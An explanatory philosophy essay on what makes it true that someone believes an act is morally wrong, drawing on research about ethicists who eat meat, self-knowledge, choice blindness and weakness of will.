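# What it means to say that someone believes an act is morally wrong

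## What is a moral belief, and what counts as evidence of one?

A moral belief is the state a person is in when they take an act to be morally right or wrong. People routinely attribute moral beliefs to someone based on what that person says, does and feels. These three kinds of evidence usually agree. When they conflict, it is unclear what the person believes and what sort of fact would settle the question.

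The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in the blog post *the moral behavior of ethics professors* (2013), imagines an ethicist who reads Peter Singer's defence of vegetarianism, along with objections and replies, and concludes that eating meat from factory-farmed mammals is morally bad. She teaches the argument and sincerely endorses it, but keeps eating as she did before. Suppose we add that she sometimes feels a twinge of guilt when she eats meat, but usually feels nothing. We would then have conflicting evidence about whether she believes that eating meat is wrong. Her teaching and occasional guilt suggest that she does, while her diet and usual lack of guilt suggest that she doesn't.

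Some people who say that eating meat is bad eat it anyway. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 573 professors in five US states, 198 of them ethicists. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals on the bad side of a nine-point scale, and 37% said they had eaten it at their last evening meal. That figure was 27% among the ethicists who had rated it bad and 52% among those who had rated it neutral or good. Their expressed views were therefore related to their reported conduct, but only loosely. Unease about eating meat is also common outside universities. In a representative German sample cited by Buttlar and Pauer (2026) in *Disentangling the meat paradox*, 66.8% of meat eaters felt conflicted about meat. People can be conflicted about their health as well as about right and wrong, so this figure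 doesn't show how many felt guilty.

### Belief as an attitude

Philosophers use "belief" in a more neutral sense than everyday English, where "I believe" often signals faith or doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), belief is roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. What they take to be the case is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can have other attitudes to a proposition besides belief. Someone can wonder whether eating meat is wrong, or fear that it is, without believing it, and this may be true of a fair number of uneasy meat eaters.

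Most of what a person believes is not on their mind at any given moment. The encyclopedia's example is Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous but seldom thinks about it. A belief that someone keeps while thinking of other things is a standing belief, and a conscious judgment that comes and goes is an occurrent one. A vegetarian who is asleep still has the standing belief that eating meat is wrong. The distinction matters for Schwitzgebel's ethicist. She may judge with complete sincerity, in front of a class, that eating meat is wrong, and it could still be an open question whether she has the standing belief that evening.

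Judging an act wrong also differs from the act merely seeming wrong. Björnsson and McPherson, in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, give the example of an oar in water that looks bent to someone who believes it is straight. Similarly, an act can seem wrong to a person who, on reflection, does not accept that it is.

### What a belief might consist in

Philosophers of mind have four main accounts of what believing is.

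Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a stored representation of it that plays the right role in one's thinking. On this view, the ethicist believes that eating meat is wrong if she has such a representation in memory and can use it to draw conclusions and make plans.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a characteristic pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to act, think or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. They ask how much of this pattern the ethicist has, for example whether she would agree if asked or hesitate over a menu.

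Interpretationists hold that a person believes whatever the best overall interpretation of their behaviour attributes to them. On this view, the ethicist has the belief if attributing it to her, along with a liking for beef, explains her conduct better than leaving it out.

Functionalists hold that a mental state's typical causes, effects and links to other mental states make it the kind of state it is. The belief that an act is wrong would then be whatever state typically results from things like moral reflection and leads to things like condemning and avoiding the act. Specifying these causes, effects and links in detail is much harder than stating the general view.

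These accounts overlap. A functionalist can also be a representationalist or an interpretationist, and many dispositionalists are essentially functionalists who define a state only by its effects, not its causes.

Philosophers developed all four mainly with ordinary factual beliefs in mind, and they have long disagreed about whether moral judgments are beliefs of that sort. Cognitivists say that to judge an act wrong is to hold a belief that describes how things are and can be true or false. Non-cognitivists say that moral judgments are attitudes closer to desires, plans or emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that, on the non-cognitivist view, a person who calls lying wrong is expressing disapproval, much as people do when they boo, rather than reporting it. Reporting it would be stating a fact about themselves.

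Björnsson and McPherson illustrate the contrast with an analogy from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper carries a grocery list, and a detective following the shopper writes down whatever goes into the cart. The two lists may match word for word, but the shopper's list is meant to guide what goes into the cart, while the detective's is meant to record it. Cognitivists take the judgment that eating meat is wrong to be like the detective's list, and non-cognitivists take it to be fundamentally like the shopper's.

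Both cognitivists and non-cognitivists can use the phrase "moral belief". In *The moral belief problem*, Sinclair (2006) distinguishes a minimal sense of belief from a robust one. In the minimal sense, a belief is any state of mind that people express by sincerely asserting a well-behaved declarative sentence. The robust sense also requires that the state have the function of matching the world. A non-cognitivist can accept that people have moral beliefs in the minimal sense only. The dispute affects how much weight to give the evidence that someone believes an act is wrong. If judging an act wrong is partly a matter of being against it, then a complete lack of reluctance to do it is stronger evidence that the person doesn't hold the belief than it would be if the judgment were purely descriptive.

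### Four things that resemble a moral belief

A person may avoid an act, complain about it and feel bad after doing it without believing that it is wrong.

Someone who objects to an act may simply dislike it rather than morally disapprove of it. In *Moral Attitudes and Moral Judgments*, Alston quotes Charles Stevenson's way of telling the two apart. A man who dislikes a kind of conduct is displeased to see it in others and annoyed to find it in himself, whereas a man who morally disapproves of it is indignant when others do it and feels guilty when he does it himself. This works well as a rough guide, but Alston objects that it cannot serve as a definition. He can find nothing that separates guilt from mere annoyance except that the guilty person is prepared to judge the act wrong, so defining moral disapproval by guilt, and guilt by moral judgment, is circular.

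Someone may also simply prefer that an act not happen. Björnsson and McPherson describe a person who wants you not to do something but insists that he wouldn't hold it against you if you did. He doesn't seem to think the act is wrong. For example, a host might hope that nobody orders the lamb because it is expensive, but not hold it against a guest who does.

Fear of punishment can make someone avoid an act just as a belief that it is wrong can. A lodger whose landlady evicts anyone who cooks meat might never cook it, tell new lodgers not to, and feel his heart race when he smells bacon on the stairs. The natural test is to remove the threat of eviction and see which of these responses remain.

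Last, a person can know that others condemn an act without believing it is wrong. An anthropologist can say which foods a community forbids, and predict who will be angry with whom, while thinking the whole code mistaken. Psychology offers some help in telling moral belief from this kind of knowledge. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* that people experience their moral convictions as universally and objectively true, and that these convictions are comparatively immune to authority or peer influence. So the more an opinion changes with the company a person is in, the less likely it is to be a moral conviction. But this is a tendency and not a criterion, since people can presumably be talked out of moral beliefs they really had.

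Björnsson and McPherson's description of a typical judgment of wrongness explains why these four fall short. The person is averse to the act; accepts that it is wrong, which is more than its seeming wrong; is ready to argue with people who disagree; has grounds of a certain kind, such as harm to others or a breach of the boundaries that sustain cooperation; and tends to be somewhat hostile to whoever does it, even if only by withholding a kindness. The lodger has the aversion but not the right kind of grounds, and the host has no hostility. Björnsson and McPherson expect people to count a state as a judgment of wrongness even when some of these marks are missing, so a missing mark is only a reason for doubt.

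Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, distinguishes four judgments: that something is bad, that it is forbidden, that it is morally wrong, and that someone is blameworthy for it. Breaking one's leg is bad, and so is an unfunny joke, but neither is morally wrong. In one experiment Malle describes, people's ratings of how bad a theft was depended on whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner, but their ratings of how morally wrong it was did not. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked professors about "morally bad", so some who rated eating meat on that side of the scale and then ate it may never have thought it wrong.

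### Eight combinations of words, deeds and feelings

If each sign is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations. For eating meat they look like this.

| Says it is wrong | Avoids it | Feels guilt or reluctance | A plain case | Does this person believe it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A vegetarian who condemns meat and would feel guilty eating it | Easy: yes |
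| Yes | Yes | No | A vegetarian who abstains on principle, calmly, and never misses it | Fairly easy: yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | The weak-willed person, who condemns meat, orders the burger and regrets it | Usually yes, but some deny it |
| Yes | No | No | The unmoved person, who calls it wrong and eats it without a qualm | Disputed |
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone who insists that meat is innocent, never eats it, and felt guilty the one time she did | Disputed |
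| No | Yes | No | Someone who can't stand the taste | Easy: no |
| No | No | Yes | The lapsed believer, who gave up a childhood ban on meat years ago, eats it and still feels guilty | Disputed |
| No | No | No | The contented meat eater | Easy: no |

The calm vegetarian is a fairly easy case because, as Alston points out, a person can make a moral judgment dispassionately. She also never eats meat, so we haven't seen whether she would feel guilty if she did.

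When a weak-willed person eats a burger and regrets it, most people's first reaction is that he believes eating meat is wrong, because that would explain his regret. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that sincerely accepting a moral judgment involves being disposed to act on it where one can, which casts some doubt on this answer. How much doubt depends on what a disposition is. Alston treats it as one force among others, so a man can have a real tendency to refuse meat even if a stronger appetite overcomes it every time.

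Philosophers disagree about whether someone believes an act is wrong if she says it is but has no motivation to avoid it and feels no regret after doing it. Some think she does, and that she shows a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it at all. Others think she is only repeating the words.

The lapsed believer is the reverse case, because she feels guilty about an act she doesn't call wrong. Räikkä (2006), in *When a Person Feels that She Is Guilty*, gives the example of a woman whose religious family taught her that going to the theatre is wrong. She rejected the taboo years ago but may still feel guilty when she goes. It seems natural to take her at her word and treat the guilt as left over from her upbringing. It is less natural to take the word of the woman who says eating meat is innocent but never eats it, because two signs count against what she says.

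People defend eating meat as "nice", "necessary", "normal" and "natural". *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* describes another way they stay comfortable with it, which is to think of food animals as having less of a mind. A contented meat eater who does this may share the vegetarian's principle about causing suffering and disagree with her about what a cow can feel, but he still doesn't believe that eating meat is wrong.

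Yes-or-no columns leave out a lot. Avoidance comes in degrees. Buttlar and Pauer cite a study in which 51% of the American vegetarians interviewed had eaten meat since becoming vegetarian. The ethicist's guilt comes and goes, so she falls between the weak-willed person and the unmoved one, and some philosophers would say she is also in between believing and not believing. A "no" under "words" may mean that the person denies the act is wrong or only that the person keeps quiet.

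### What makes the attribution true, and what supports it

If someone says that an ethicist believes eating meat is wrong, we can ask what would make this claim about the ethicist true and what evidence there is for it. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but the fever itself is a raised body temperature, whatever the thermometer shows. With belief, it is harder to separate the evidence from the thing itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief puts the issue in terms of action. Nearly everyone agrees that a disposition to act as though something is so is good evidence that a person believes it. Dispositionalists say that believing it just is having such dispositions overall, while their opponents take the dispositions to be an outward sign of something else.

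A dispositionalist who counts feelings among the relevant dispositions will also regard the ethicist's tendency to feel guilty as part of her belief, so the less she has of that tendency, the less she has of the belief. A representationalist can regard the same guilt as an effect of a stored representation, useful for detecting the representation but not essential to it.

Someone can hold a moral belief and give others no evidence of it. The encyclopedia mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but keeps the opinion to himself. He is hard to accommodate on a purely behavioural account, except by appeal to what he would say if the political climate changed. Most dispositionalists now also take into account what he silently says to himself and the disapproval he privately feels.

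Evidence can also mislead, because no single sign shows a belief on its own. People who believe it will rain take umbrellas only if they think umbrellas keep the rain off and want to stay dry. Likewise, refusing a steak is evidence of a moral belief, and eating one is evidence against it, only on certain assumptions about what else the person wants and thinks.

In practice, these signs are not independent. Schwitzgebel and Rust remark that moral attitudes are mostly accessible only through self-report, and their figures for eating meat were also self-reports, so a survey like theirs compares what people say is wrong with what they say they eat. Respondents understated how much meat they ate. Of those who claimed one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat the evening before, whereas honest and accurate answers would have produced a figure between 7% and 14%.

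A researcher could follow an ethicist for a year, log each meal and ask how she feels at each one. Two readers of the log might still disagree about whether she believes that eating meat is wrong. More observation could settle the matter if they make different predictions about what she will do or feel next year. But if they agree about everything she has done and felt, and would do and feel, they are disagreeing about what a moral belief is.

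## Is sincerely saying that an act is wrong enough?

The simplest way to find out whether someone believes that eating meat is wrong is to ask her, and people normally accept the answer. Edward Mark points out in *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that it would be odd not to. If a friend says she thinks there is beer in the fridge, it makes sense to ask why she thinks so, but it would be pedantic to ask how she knows that she thinks it.

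Philosophers call this presumption first-person authority, and they explain it in two different ways. Many hold that people know their own minds especially well. Alex Byrne, in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, distinguishes privileged access (being more likely to be right about one's own mental states than about other things) from peculiar access (having a way to find out about one's own mental states that nobody else can use). Others regard the authority as a social convention. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) links to Wittgenstein, someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how such conversations work. Such a convention could be useful even if people were often wrong about themselves, so the case for believing what they say about themselves depends mostly on whether they do know their own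 minds.

### Looking at the act instead of at oneself

Many philosophers now explain this knowledge using an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. You think about governments and armies, not about your own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the belief to what it is about. Likewise, a woman who wonders whether she thinks eating meat is wrong will think about animals, farms and what people need to eat. If she concludes that it is wrong, she can report that she thinks so.

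It is puzzling that thinking about cows should tell her anything about herself. Richard Moran explains this by distinguishing finding out from making up one's mind. A dinner guest has to find out what is for dinner, while a restaurant customer with a menu decides what to eat. Moran thinks that "what do I believe?" is normally like the customer's question. The woman settles what she believes by working out what is true, and deliberating would be pointless if her conclusion had no bearing on what she then believed.

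Byrne's explanation requires only that someone follow the rule "if eating meat is wrong, believe that you believe it is wrong". She can't reason from the premise that eating meat is wrong unless she believes it, so whenever she follows the rule she forms a true belief about herself, even if eating meat isn't wrong. Matthew Boyle calls such an inference "mad", since the wrongness of eating meat is no evidence that any particular person thinks it wrong. He may be right about how the reasoning would look to her, but her answer is no less reliable for that.

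A bigger difficulty here is that considering a question can create a belief as well as reveal one. A man who has never thought about eating octopus may decide within ten seconds that it is wrong. He is then correct when he says he thinks so, but his answer doesn't explain why he ordered the pasta last week. Mark adds that the transparency method can reveal beliefs only as commitments, not as dispositions. The woman who rejected her family's ban on going to the theatre still feels guilty there. If she considers whether going is wrong, she finds nothing wrong with it and says that she doesn't think it is wrong. She couldn't learn from this procedure whether the old conviction still influences her.

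Moran would say that if she could detect such a conviction only by watching herself, she would be alienated from it, and that seems a fair description. But philosophers who share his view generally accept that people can have alienated attitudes and learn about them by self-observation, so even they don't claim that deliberation reveals all of a person's attitudes.

### "It is wrong, but I don't believe it is"

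"It's raining, but I don't think it's raining" could be true, since it often rains without people realising, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. This is Moore's paradox, and "eating meat is wrong, but I don't think it is wrong" sounds just as bad. Some philosophers conclude from such sentences that a rational person must know what she believes. Smithies, for instance, argues that it is always irrational to believe one, and that people who didn't know their own beliefs would be liable to do so. But this sets a very high standard of rationality, and actual people may not meet it.

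It is safer to conclude only that someone who asserts that eating meat is wrong presents herself as believing it. That is why she can't sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. But a liar can't sensibly add this either, so the paradox doesn't show that the speaker actually has the belief.

The paradox also offers a way to test expressivism, the non-cognitivist view that moral sentences express attitudes such as disapproval. Woods (2014) argues in *Expressivism and Moore's Paradox* that if moral claims express such attitudes in the way that ordinary assertions express beliefs, then "murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as paradoxical as "murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong".

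Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked English speakers whether sentences like these make sense. The sentences were about murder, volunteering, eating meat and "what she did". They compared these with sentences about somebody else, such as "murder is wrong but Ann doesn't think that it is wrong". In a preliminary study, the "I don't think" sentences were about as odd with "wrong" as with the non-moral word "common". The "I don't disapprove" sentences were also odder than their third-person counterparts, but by less, and participants were about as likely to accept them as to reject them. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén suspected that some participants were taking "wrong" to mean "what people call wrong". When they added "that's my opinion" after the moral claim, participants rejected the "I don't disapprove" sentences more often than not.

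Their method probably exaggerates the contrast between thinking and disapproving, because they excluded participants who didn't find the "I don't think" sentences odd or didn't find the third-person ones acceptable. Everyone who remained was therefore bound to find "I don't think" strange. The exclusions reduced the first comparison from 80 people to 48.

Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner have since run a much larger preregistered study, with 1,200 participants. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, gives their abstract. They found that moral sentences resemble Moore's paradox in important ways, but that participants found it "largely acceptable" to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. They conclude that moral language does not express disapproval in the way that ordinary statements express belief. Both teams find that denying disapproval is less odd than denying belief, but they disagree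 about how odd denying disapproval is. This gives some support to the person who calls eating meat wrong and has nothing against it, because many speakers hear no contradiction in what she says. It doesn't settle whether she believes that eating meat is wrong, since people can find a sentence acceptable even if it isn't true of anyone.

### Four ways that words can mislead

A man on a date with a vegetarian tells her that he thinks eating meat is wrong. If he doesn't think so, he is lying, and his statement isn't an avowal. Researchers have techniques for getting honest answers, but people can answer honestly and still be mistaken about what they believe.

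He might instead be deceiving himself. He would like to be the kind of man she admires, so he dwells on the arguments against meat, avoids thinking about how little they move him, and sincerely tells her that he agrees with her. This is hard to distinguish from changing his mind. Johansson, Hall and Gärdenfors raise the problem for preferences: if the best way for someone to trick others into thinking he has a preference is to trick himself as well, he may end up really having it. In the same way, the man could end up really believing that eating meat is wrong.

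Confabulation is giving an explanation that one believes but that has little to do with the real causes. A woman might say that she gave up meat because of what happens in slaughterhouses, when in fact she did it because her sister had. She could be mistaken about why she gave up meat and still be right that she believes eating it is wrong.

A person can be wrong about herself without having a motive or inventing a story. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Kate believes her therapist when he wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother. Someone could form a false belief about her own moral opinions in the same way, for example if a friend keeps telling her that she obviously disapproves of his divorce.

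Psychologists have a lot of evidence about confabulation. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson described people who chose among identical products. They said they had chosen by quality, but what seemed to matter was each product's position relative to the others. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's reports on their own mental processes are too inaccurate to suggest generally reliable introspection. Wilson later conceded that the argument was wrong about responses that the conscious self does cause. Even where the argument holds, it concerns the causes of a choice, and none of these people was wrong about which product they had picked.

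More recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report five studies with a total of 1,144 people. In the main studies, participants made a hundred choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given to each feature. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Accurate reports don't prove introspection, because people can also work out what they are doing from their own behaviour or from general ideas about how minds work, as *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains. So Morris and colleagues showed all of the choices to observers and paid them to estimate the weights accurately.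 The observers' estimates were less accurate than the reports of the people who had made the choices.

Choosing a flat is not much like judging an act wrong, and people have more reason to flatter themselves about their morals than about their choice of flat. Still, Nisbett and Wilson's findings do not show that people know nothing about why they think what they do. The woman with the vegetarian sister may be right that the slaughterhouses are the reason for her judgment. But if her judgment rests on wanting to be like her sister, that is some reason to doubt that it is a moral judgment, because moral judgments typically rest on grounds such as harm to others.

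### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson. He proposes that people learn what they believe through the same "mindreading" system they use to understand others, rather than through a separate inner sense. In his account, this system evolved for understanding others, and people later came to use it on themselves. They work out what they think from sensory evidence, including the words they hear in their heads, together with what they know of the situation.

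Krista Lawlor, who also thinks self-knowledge requires interpretation, describes a woman who finds herself thinking "have another" as she stands beside her son's crib. Hearing the words doesn't tell her whether she wants another child or is just daydreaming. She might imagine holding a newborn, notice that this makes her happy, and conclude that she wants one. Similarly, someone who looks at a lamb chop and thinks "poor thing" has to work out whether she believes eating it is wrong or is only feeling sentimental.

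If this is right, a person has real but limited authority about her moral beliefs. She has evidence that nobody else has, such as her silent remarks and passing feelings, and she is always there to observe what she does. But she is still interpreting evidence, which can mislead her. Critics reply that this ignores the difference between knowing one's own mind and knowing someone else's. A woman who had to infer from her grocery receipts that she thinks eating meat is wrong would hardly seem to hold the view as her own.

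Carruthers and Moran may be describing different situations. When someone thinks an issue through, her conclusion is usually a good guide to what she now believes. But if she is trying to say what she has thought all along, she may have little to rely on besides memory and inference, so false evidence about her earlier answers should be able to mislead her.

### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, created such false evidence with a magic trick. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as prostitution, government surveillance of email and sheltering immigrants due for deportation.

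The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered another set of statements, some of which had the opposite meaning. The participants' ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the state ought to be *forbidden* to carry out mass surveillance of email now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be *permitted* to. The experimenters then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed.

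Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, typically by saying that they must have misread the question, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. At least once, 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view, in the unanimous judgment of three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. The opinions involved were not lukewarm, since the missed reversals changed ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People noticed more often when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

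Hall and colleagues call this choice blindness. One interpretation is that the participants held a moral belief throughout and were briefly mistaken about what it was. On this view, someone who opposed surveillance still opposed it when her own handwriting misled her into saying otherwise. That would be a clear failure of first-person authority.

Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett interpret many cases of choice blindness differently. On the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020), Bortolotti explains that people may change their choice during the experiment. They would then be right about what they now think, and unaware only that they had changed their choice. Experiments on non-moral choices lend this some support. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people come to like the swapped-in option more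 in the seconds after the switch.

A third possibility is that many participants had no settled belief to be wrong about or to change. Hall and colleagues consider using choice blindness to test whether an attitude is real, but they are reluctant to because it would imply that half of the Swedish population has no articulated attitude to the most prominent moral issues of the day. That conclusion is uncomfortable but not absurd. A person with no stable verdict on surveillance can still know a lot about it, care about it, see force in the moral arguments on both sides, and mark a 7 because the form requires a number.

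We can't tell from the experiment which of these readings is right, because the researchers explained the trick to everyone straight afterwards. It would help to ask the same people again a week later, without the form and without having explained the trick. If most went back to their first answer, that would suggest they had believed it all along and had been mistaken about what they believed. If they kept the new answer, they had probably changed their minds. If their answers varied with no pattern, they may never have had a settled view. The right reading might well differ from one participant to another.

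Evans's transparency account describes one way people can answer questions about their beliefs, but the results count against treating it as the only way. Participants who had considered surveillance afresh and answered on that basis should have noticed that the sentence in front of them was the opposite of what they thought. Many evidently relied on the form instead. The experiment covered only debatable questions, so it gives no reason to think that a sleight of hand could get people to defend torturing children for fun.

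### Saying it to show whose side one is on

Someone who says "I believe that eating meat is wrong" can show her loyalties as well as make a claim about meat. Remarks about the status of morality can also affect how others see the speaker. Moss et al. (2025) found that people see objectivists, who treat moral questions as having a single right answer, as more morally serious than relativists but less tolerant and empathic. A person may therefore have social reasons for taking a moral position and stating it firmly. She may still be sincere, but hold the position partly because of what it means to her and her friends.

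Ordinary people seem to recognise this. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States. It distinguishes epistemic beliefs, which serve mainly to represent the world accurately, from non-epistemic ones, which serve purposes such as showing loyalty, preserving an identity or managing emotions.

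In their first study, participants read short stories about a character who holds a belief either out of concern for the truth or for another motive, such as loyalty. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his friend John stole from a charity and doesn't accept it. Some participants read that Adam cares about the truth and would accept strong evidence. Others read that he wants to be loyal and would struggle to accept John's guilt whatever the evidence. When the motive was loyalty or something similar, participants were more likely to say that the character "believes" rather than "thinks" the claim, that he simply believes it rather than giving it some probability, and that he "decided to believe" it rather than "decided whether to believe" it. These differences remained when the researchers took into account how certain the character seemed.

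The second study tested the reverse inference, from a person's wording to her attitude. Participants read about two people who told a survey company that they agreed with a claim, such as that chickens feel fear before slaughter. One said "I believe" and the other said "I think". Participants expected the one who said "I think" to be more willing to change her mind in response to evidence and slightly more interested in accuracy. The other two contrasts, simple assertion versus a stated probability and "decided to" versus "decided whether to", had similar effects.

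In the third study, participants predicted people's actions. Some actions, such as anonymously donating $1,000 to research on threats from alien life, are useful only if the belief is true. Others, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts, send a message whether or not the belief is true. Participants linked the first kind more closely than the second with the person who said "I think" or gave a probability. But they generally expected the other person to be more likely to take either kind of action, probably because that person sounded more certain.

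The effects were fairly small, and they concern how people attribute beliefs, which may not match how beliefs work. Vesga and colleagues also acknowledge rival explanations. For example, participants might recognise only one kind of belief and think that loyalty sometimes distorts it. Applying the results to moral beliefs is harder still. In the second study, participants had to say who was following the evidence and who was following their values, "things like their morals, loyalties, and religious faith". That contrast makes sense for the question of whether chickens feel fear, but a person's morals are relevant to judging whether killing chickens is wrong. There is also no obvious counterpart to the anonymous donation, since no later event will show whether the moral claim was true.

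### What a sincere answer settles

Sincerity rules out lying, and it is good evidence of what a person accepts when she speaks, but weaker evidence of what she accepts at any other time. Many of the people in the park were presumably sincere when they marked their answers, and sincere again minutes later when they defended the opposite.

Someone who sincerely says that an act is wrong can also be committing herself to live by that judgment. The philosopher Victoria McGeer compares self-knowledge to a driver's knowledge of where her car is going. A passenger may see where it is going, but the driver knows because she is steering. Similarly, a woman who says she thinks eating meat is wrong can make her life fit her words by changing what she eats. This gives her an authority about her own beliefs that no observer has, but only as long as she acts on what she says.

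On his blog The Splintered Mind, Schwitzgebel describes Ralph, a philosophy professor who sincerely maintains that women are as intelligent as men and can cite the evidence. But Ralph needs more convincing that an essay is intelligent if a woman wrote it, and he comes home full of praise for the men in his seminar. His wife asks whether he really believes what he says about equality. According to Schwitzgebel, people attribute beliefs both to report what someone would endorse and to predict and explain what he will do. A single attribution usually serves both purposes, but in Ralph's case it can't. His wife already knows what he would say, but that doesn't help her much in predicting how he will mark the next essay by a woman. Philosophers dispute whether endorsement without the matching conduct is enough for belief.

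## Can people believe an act is wrong and keep doing it?

One approach is to judge what people believe only by what they do, since their words can mislead. On the simplest version of this approach, a man who keeps eating meat doesn't believe that eating meat is wrong, whatever he tells his friends.

People can believe an act is wrong and still do it, because what they do also depends on what else they believe and want. Three people at a barbecue might all believe that eating meat is wrong. One refuses the sausages. Another eats one because she thinks it contains only soya. The third eats one because his host cooked it specially, and he would rather do something wrong than hurt her. To avoid being wrong about people like the last two, a definition of the belief in terms of behaviour has to add conditions, such as that the believer refuses meat if he recognises it as meat and if there is nothing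 he wants more. But recognising and wanting are also states of mind, so a definition with these conditions no longer explains belief in terms of outward behaviour alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957.

Even a thousand acts may reveal little about a person's beliefs if they are all performed under the same threat. A Muscovite who silently opposed the purges in 1937 may have gone to work every day just like a neighbour who approved of them. Appealing to what he would have said in a freer climate, or to what a newly paralysed person would do if she recovered, soon becomes unwieldy. Nancy Cartwright has pointed out, however, that even respectable claims in physics often hold only if all else is equal. Her point is a fair defence of the idea that believing involves tendencies to act, but it doesn't help an observer tell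 the two neighbours apart.

Without such a threat, a long record is better evidence of what someone believes than a single act is. A person might eat one sausage because they mistook it for soya, but they couldn't keep making that mistake for ten years.

### Why someone might eat what he says is wrong

Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering*, mention a colleague who confessed that he routinely eats meat even though he "knows" it is wrong. There are at least five ways to explain someone like him.

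Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong may keep eating it because he is weak-willed. He judges that he ought to refuse meat and wants to act on that judgment, but he gives in to his appetite. Harry Frankfurt's work on conflicting desires helps to describe this. An addict may crave a drug and also want to stop taking it. If he wants to act on the desire to stop, he has what psychologists call a metadesire, a preference about which of his desires he acts on.

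Someone who believes an act is wrong may keep doing it because he has a reason that he thinks outweighs the wrong. A man with anaemia might think that there is something wrong with eating beef but that his health matters more. He isn't acting against his overall judgment, and he may feel no need to apologise.

Someone who condemns meat in company and eats it at home is a hypocrite, but that alone doesn't show whether he believes eating meat is wrong. Some hypocrites don't believe what they preach, while others do and hide their lapses for that reason.

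His confidence may also change with his situation. Rowbottom develops this explanation in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*, using Schwitzgebel's example of Kaipeng, who sincerely accepts the Stoic arguments that death is not bad and then trembles on the battlefield. Kaipeng's confidence that death is bad might be 0.1 on the assumption that death isn't imminent and 0.9 on the assumption that it is. When he reaches the battlefield and realises that he may soon die, the second figure applies. Alternatively, fear might change the figure itself while his information stays the same.

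The same could happen with meat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man is 0.7 confident at his desk that eating meat is wrong but only 0.4 confident at dinner with a lamb chop in front of him, and that believing something takes a confidence above 0.5. He then holds this belief at his desk but not at dinner, so he never acts against what he believes at the time. People who are unsure to begin with may be especially prone to this, because the smell of food may be enough to dispel their doubts. In a readers' poll on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2012), more than half of the meat-eaters said they had ethical doubts about eating meat.

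Schwitzgebel objects that, on this approach, we can't say what someone believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. Rowbottom replies that confidence need not change with every change of scene, only with certain triggers, so there can be a clear answer about what the person mowing believes. Schwitzgebel also objects that a person can sincerely judge one thing and react in the opposite way at the same moment. Rowbottom answers that this is hard to distinguish from rapid fluctuation, and that people can be mistaken about how confident they are. These replies make the view difficult to refute, but Rowbottom claims only that it may explain some cases. It seems a poor explanation of a man who says "I really shouldn't be eating this" between mouthfuls.

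Finally, the colleague may not believe that eating meat is wrong. He may have picked up the sentence from people he respects and used it only in conversation.

One dinner is compatible with all five explanations, but they lead us to expect different things elsewhere.

| Explanation | He orders Friday's lunch on Monday | A friend asks him mid-meal whether it is wrong | A meat-free dish is just as tasty and cheap |
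|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | Orders lentils | Says yes | Takes it, perhaps with relief |
| Stronger reason (anaemia) | Orders beef | Says yes, but he needs the iron | Takes it if it has enough iron |
| Hypocrisy without belief | Orders beef if nobody will find out | Answers to suit the friend | Takes it when others are watching |
| Shift in confidence | Orders lentils | Says no, or that he isn't sure | Probably takes it if he has any doubt left |
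| No belief, but no pretence | Orders what he likes | Says yes out of habit | Chooses either |

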